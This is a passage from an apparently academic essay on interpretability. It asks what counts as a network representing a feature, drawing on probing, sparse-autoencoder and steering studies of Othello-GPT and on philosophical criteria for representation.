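The edits do not show which variable the network uses either, because they changed a disc without changing whose turn it was. When Black is to move, turning a white disc black is the same as turning "yours" into "mine", so both descriptions predict the same new legal moves. Changing only the network's record of the turn could distinguish the two descriptions. The network would then predict the other player's moves if it stored colours and combined them with the turn, but its predictions would stay the same if it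 stored "mine" and "yours".

Besides the success of the linear probes, Nanda and colleagues had other evidence for "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network builds the board from the current player's point of view. They warned that their predecessors' choice of labels showed the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", but they did not claim to have a neutral way of choosing labels. They imagined a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between them. They thought that whether this neuron represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly might be "in the eye of the beholder". The network's use of the neuron gives some reason to prefer squared distance, because Newton's law divides by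 it.

### Board features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could have revealed "mine" and "yours" without anyone thinking of them first. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and found that interpretable latents typically did track the board relative to the player to move. But they computed their scores only from activations just before White's moves, when "mine" always means white, so the scores cannot show whether "mine" and "yours" fit better than "black" and "white".

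The study used two measures, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single latent for each square and colour. Board reconstruction combines latents. It selects those that indicated a given disc with at least 95 per cent precision on other games, then predicts that the disc is present whenever any of them fires.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
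|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on Othello-GPT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An example shows how the autoencoder can do so much better on one measure than on the other. Suppose four latents each respond to a different arrangement of discs that includes a white disc on D4, and each fires on a quarter of the boards with that disc. Every latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is only 0.4. But if at least one of the four fires whenever the disc is there, together they detect it perfectly.

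The number of board features that autoencoders recover therefore depends on what counts as recovery. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search for individual latents that classified the state of a square with high precision and recall. That search found such latents for only 33 of the 192 combinations of square and state.

Othello is also a difficult case for a method that assumes sparsity, because every square has a state on every move. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) report in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the number of active latents in some layers of their own Othello model approached the layer's 128 dimensions, whereas 10 to 20 active latents are typical for a 512-dimensional layer in a language model. The low coverage may therefore be weaker evidence about autoencoders trained on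 language.

These scores also don't show whether the network computes with single squares or with arrangements. If it uses single squares, the autoencoder has combined variables that the network keeps separate, which the sparsity penalty encourages. If it uses arrangements, each linear probe adds up several of the network's features. The successful edits are evidence that it uses single squares, but adding a square's probe vector might also change the arrangements that contain that square.

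### Philosophical criteria for representation

When a classifier can decode information from brain activity, neuroscientists often infer that the activity represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argued that this inference fails because a classifier can use information that the brain does not. To strengthen the inference, they suggested checking whether the decoded activity also predicts the subject's behaviour. By the same test, an activation's position along a direction in a network should predict both the label and what the network does.

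Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for a language model to represent a property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call them information, use and misrepresentation. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible, in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong.

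The "mine" directions in Othello-GPT meet all three criteria fairly well. Probes read the board from them, and the edits changed the network's moves. After the edits, the network also misrepresented the game, because it chose moves for a board that did not match it. The researchers caused this mistake, but Harding requires only that mistakes be possible.

Critics doubt that Harding's last criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, is needed. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. The paper also objects that Harding's criteria are tied to a particular task, which is useful for applied work but undesirable in a general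 theory.

Herrmann and Levinstein have a narrower aim, which is to say when an internal state counts as something like a belief. They propose four standards:

- **Accuracy:** the direction should generally give the right answer on subjects the model knows about. They equate this with Harding's information criterion.
- **Coherence:** its answers should fit together logically. For instance, it should not mark both a statement and its negation as true.
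- **Uniformity:** the same direction should work across subjects, without a new probe for each.
- **Use:** the model's behaviour should depend on the state, so that corrupting it makes the model's answers worse.

These criteria mainly separate information that the network uses from information that is merely present. They do not require a probe's direction to be the one along which the network writes the feature, so a reading direction that cancels interference could meet all of them. Uniformity comes closest to excluding a probe that blends correlated features, because such a probe will tend to fail on subjects where the correlation disappears. The criteria do not settle which vector, if any, should be credited with the representation, and researchers have answered that question in several ways.

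### The probe as a measuring instrument

One answer is that only the network's own features represent anything, and that a probe measures them, well or badly. The best argument for this view is that the probe can change while the network stays the same. In the two-feature example, the probe's direction differed by 37 degrees depending on whether the second feature occurred in the probe's training data. Changing that data cannot change what the network represents, so the probe's direction cannot be what represents the feature.

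Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns supports this view, since a large weight may only cancel noise. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) takes a similar position on Othello-GPT, concluding that autoencoders give more robust and better separated features, whereas linear probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. The claim about probes is reasonable, but the one about autoencoders is harder to accept because the dictionaries they learn change with size and random initialization.

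That instability is the main difficulty for this answer. We can tell that a thermometer is badly calibrated because we have other ways to measure temperature. If probes and autoencoders disagree about a large language model, we may have no third method accurate enough for us to decide between them. The answer could still be true, but in many cases nobody could yet apply it.

### Attribution to the direction that works

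Another answer is that the representation should be attributed to the probe's direction if changing the activation along it affects the rest of the network as the researcher's interpretation predicts. Nanda and colleagues come close to this view when they treat their edits as confirmation that each direction matches the way the network uses it. On this view, a direction can qualify even if it is a sum of others, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors.

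The Othello edits are stronger evidence than most steering experiments because the researchers predicted the entire set of legal moves, not just a tendency to give one kind of answer. A vector that also disturbed neighbouring squares would usually have added wrong moves or removed right ones. The edits averaged only 0.10 errors, so such side effects were probably rare, though this doesn't rule out side effects that leave the legal moves unchanged.

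These edits still have the limits of other interventions. Edits along different directions can succeed, and an edit can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Anyone who defends this answer therefore has to count unwanted effects as failures and show that the network uses the pathway on ordinary inputs. These requirements bring the answer much closer to the first one, because a direction that meets them would have to change one variable the network depends on and leave the others alone.

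### When the unit is larger than a direction

A third answer is that the unit of representation can be a subspace, a space spanned by several directions, or that several descriptions of the unit are equally good. Othello-GPT already gives some support to this. For each square, the probe has three weight vectors, and its probability for "mine" is

exp(w_mine·h) / (exp(w_mine·h) + exp(w_yours·h) + exp(w_empty·h)).

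If we add the same vector q to all three probe vectors, every term is multiplied by exp(q·h), and the probabilities stay the same. The probe's accuracy therefore determines only the differences between the vectors, such as w_mine − w_yours, which span a plane. But steering along w_mine + q can have a very different effect from steering along w_mine. Regularisation discourages a large shared component, which may help explain why steering along a single probe vector worked.

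The days of the week are a clearer case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange them in a circle, and interventions suggested that the models use this circle in problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. In an idealised version, the model places day k at

(cos(360k/7), sin(360k/7)),

with angles in degrees and Monday at k = 0. A linear probe along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values for the other days. With a threshold of 0.8, it identifies Monday perfectly, and similar probes work for every other day.

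The model's variable is the position on the circle, not any of these seven directions. Moving two days forward means rotating the plane by about 103 degrees, whereas steering adds a vector along a probe direction. Starting at Thursday and adding Monday's vector once gives a point exactly halfway between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday, at less than half the normal distance from the centre. Adding it twice gives a point whose direction is closer to Monday's than to any other day's. A researcher could therefore steer successfully from Thursday to Monday without discovering that the feature has two dimensions.

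Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, show that the 192 Othello directions also have a more compact description. Their probe learns a vector r for each of the 64 squares, a vector f for each of the three states and a linear map M that turns the activation into a matrix. Its score for a square and a state is

rᵀM(h)f.

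For a fixed square and state, this is still linear in h, so the new probe gives an ordinary linear probe for each combination. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the separate probes used 98,304. Compressing the separate probes to about the same size with a generic method gave only 85 per cent accuracy. The squares' vectors also reflected the layout of the board, with about 60 per cent of their nearest neighbours being the vectors of adjacent squares, far more than for probes trained on artificial encodings.

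Edits based on either description reduced errors in the network's moves almost to zero. The researchers tried many strengths for each test case, so these figures are probably optimistic, though not obviously more so for one description than the other. We therefore cannot tell from successful steering whether the network has 192 separate features or builds them from squares and states. Lee and colleagues state that they are not claiming the network itself uses the square and state vectors.

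Attributing the representation to a subspace also needs a limit, because the whole activation space is a subspace that contains everything the network represents at that layer. A claim about a subspace is informative only if no smaller one would be enough. For the days of the week, one dimension is too few and two are enough in the idealised model. The plane of the circle is therefore not arbitrary, even though the circle has no privileged axes.

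### Grading the claim

A fourth answer is to report exactly what the evidence supports instead of giving one verdict. Shi and colleagues define six levels of claim about a feature. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the "mine" and "yours" variable in Othello-GPT.

| Level | What it requires | Evidence in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a method that ignores the activations | Yes: 99.6% accuracy, against 61.8% for always choosing the most likely state |
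| 2. Accessibility | A stated class of decoders recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | Yes, for classification by linear probes |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | Not established by probe accuracy |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour | Not tested by the probe experiments |
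| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Strong evidence that behaviour changes; the pathway is less certain |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions on behaviour and internal activity | Incomplete |

Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the legal moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. This was unexpected, because a network that works out legal moves from the board should represent the complete board first. Editing the board still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore have several ways to find legal moves, only some of which require the full board.

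Shi and colleagues do not assume that evidence for one level implies the levels below it. For example, a researcher might change behaviour by intervening on a feature without identifying its direction. This makes the levels useful for deciding what a probe study may claim. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026) trained linear probes on Othello-GPT to separate legal moves from illegal ones and to distinguish three kinds of rule violation. They claim that the activations contain this information and leave causal claims for later work.

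Cao and colleagues also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that led to the same board. So even if a probe decodes every square accurately, the network's predictions may depend on more than the board.

Grading makes claims more precise, but researchers still have to choose a feature. Identification applies only if there are feature directions to recover, and causal deployment applies only if a pathway has been claimed. Colour reached the first two levels with a nonlinear probe, and edits based on that probe changed the network's moves. A researcher who looked only at those levels could have reported the results correctly and still thought that colour was the network's variable.

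### Three test cases

The answers differ most when the probe's direction blends several features, when the concept is made of several features, and when the network does not seem to use the information the probe finds.

| Attribution goes to | Blended direction that steers | Concept made of several features | Accurate probe whose removal changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own features | Each feature in the blend | The parts, unless later layers use the whole | Nothing, if the network does not use the information |
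| A direction that works | The blend, if it has only the predicted effects | The whole, if changing it has the predicted effect | Nothing so far |
| A subspace | The space spanned by the features | The space spanned by the parts | Possibly a larger space with other copies |
| A graded claim | Decoding and causal influence, but not identification | Decoding; the rest depends on tests | Decoding only |

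The difference of means from the correlated two-feature data is u = d₁ + 0.8d₂ = (1.48, 0.64). If one later layer reads the first feature along (1, −0.75) and another reads the second along (0, 1.25), adding u raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.8. A researcher who measures only behaviour that depends on the first feature will see a complete success. If the researcher also measures behaviour that depends on the second, the side effect appears, and u no longer qualifies even as a direction that works. The truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct may be a similar blend, since removing it affected answers but the latents most aligned with it had only a modest effect.

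Now suppose that the later layers read only the sum f₁ + f₂, along (1, 0.5). The sum is then the variable that the network uses, and splitting u into two features would misdescribe what the network uses. But d₁, d₂ and u all raise the sum, so knowing that the network uses it gives no reason to prefer one of them as the direction along which the network must write it.

The same test applies to a concept made of several features, such as "athlete" in the earlier example, where the probe adds up features for different sports. A researcher could lower the baseball feature and raise the basketball feature by amounts that leave the probe's score unchanged. If the network's later behaviour depends only on whether someone is an athlete, it should stay the same. If the network starts to write about a different sport, it also uses the individual sport features. One later layer may use the sum while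 another uses a particular sport, in which case the network has a variable for athletes as well as variables for the sports.

If no layer uses the sum, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "represents". Both sides can accept that the network has features for different sports and that a probe can combine them to recognise athletes, and they would expect the same results from every experiment. Some people would say that a network with this information represents athletes, just as a list of all the baseball and basketball players in a town contains information about its athletes. Others would use "represents" only for variables that the network computes with.

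Small Othello models seem not to use some of the information that probes can read from them. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that a model with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read the board state from this model about as well as from the first layer of larger models. However, Hazineh and colleagues concluded that the small model did not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a model with four layers and one head did. The small model meets Harding's information criterion but not the use criterion.

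Part of the disagreement about such cases is factual. If removing the probe's direction has no effect, that may only mean that the network has another copy of the information or compensates for the loss, though a one-layer model has less room to compensate. Researchers who attribute the representation to a subspace are right to ask what happens when every copy that a probe can read is removed.

If the network doesn't use the information, only the definition of "represents" remains in dispute. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a philosophical tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If that is all representation requires, a successful probe is direct evidence of it, and the one-layer model represents the board, though it does not by Harding's criteria. The dispute about a blended direction is about more than definitions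 when later layers use its parts separately, because changing one part while holding the other fixed can then show that the blend is not the variable the network uses.
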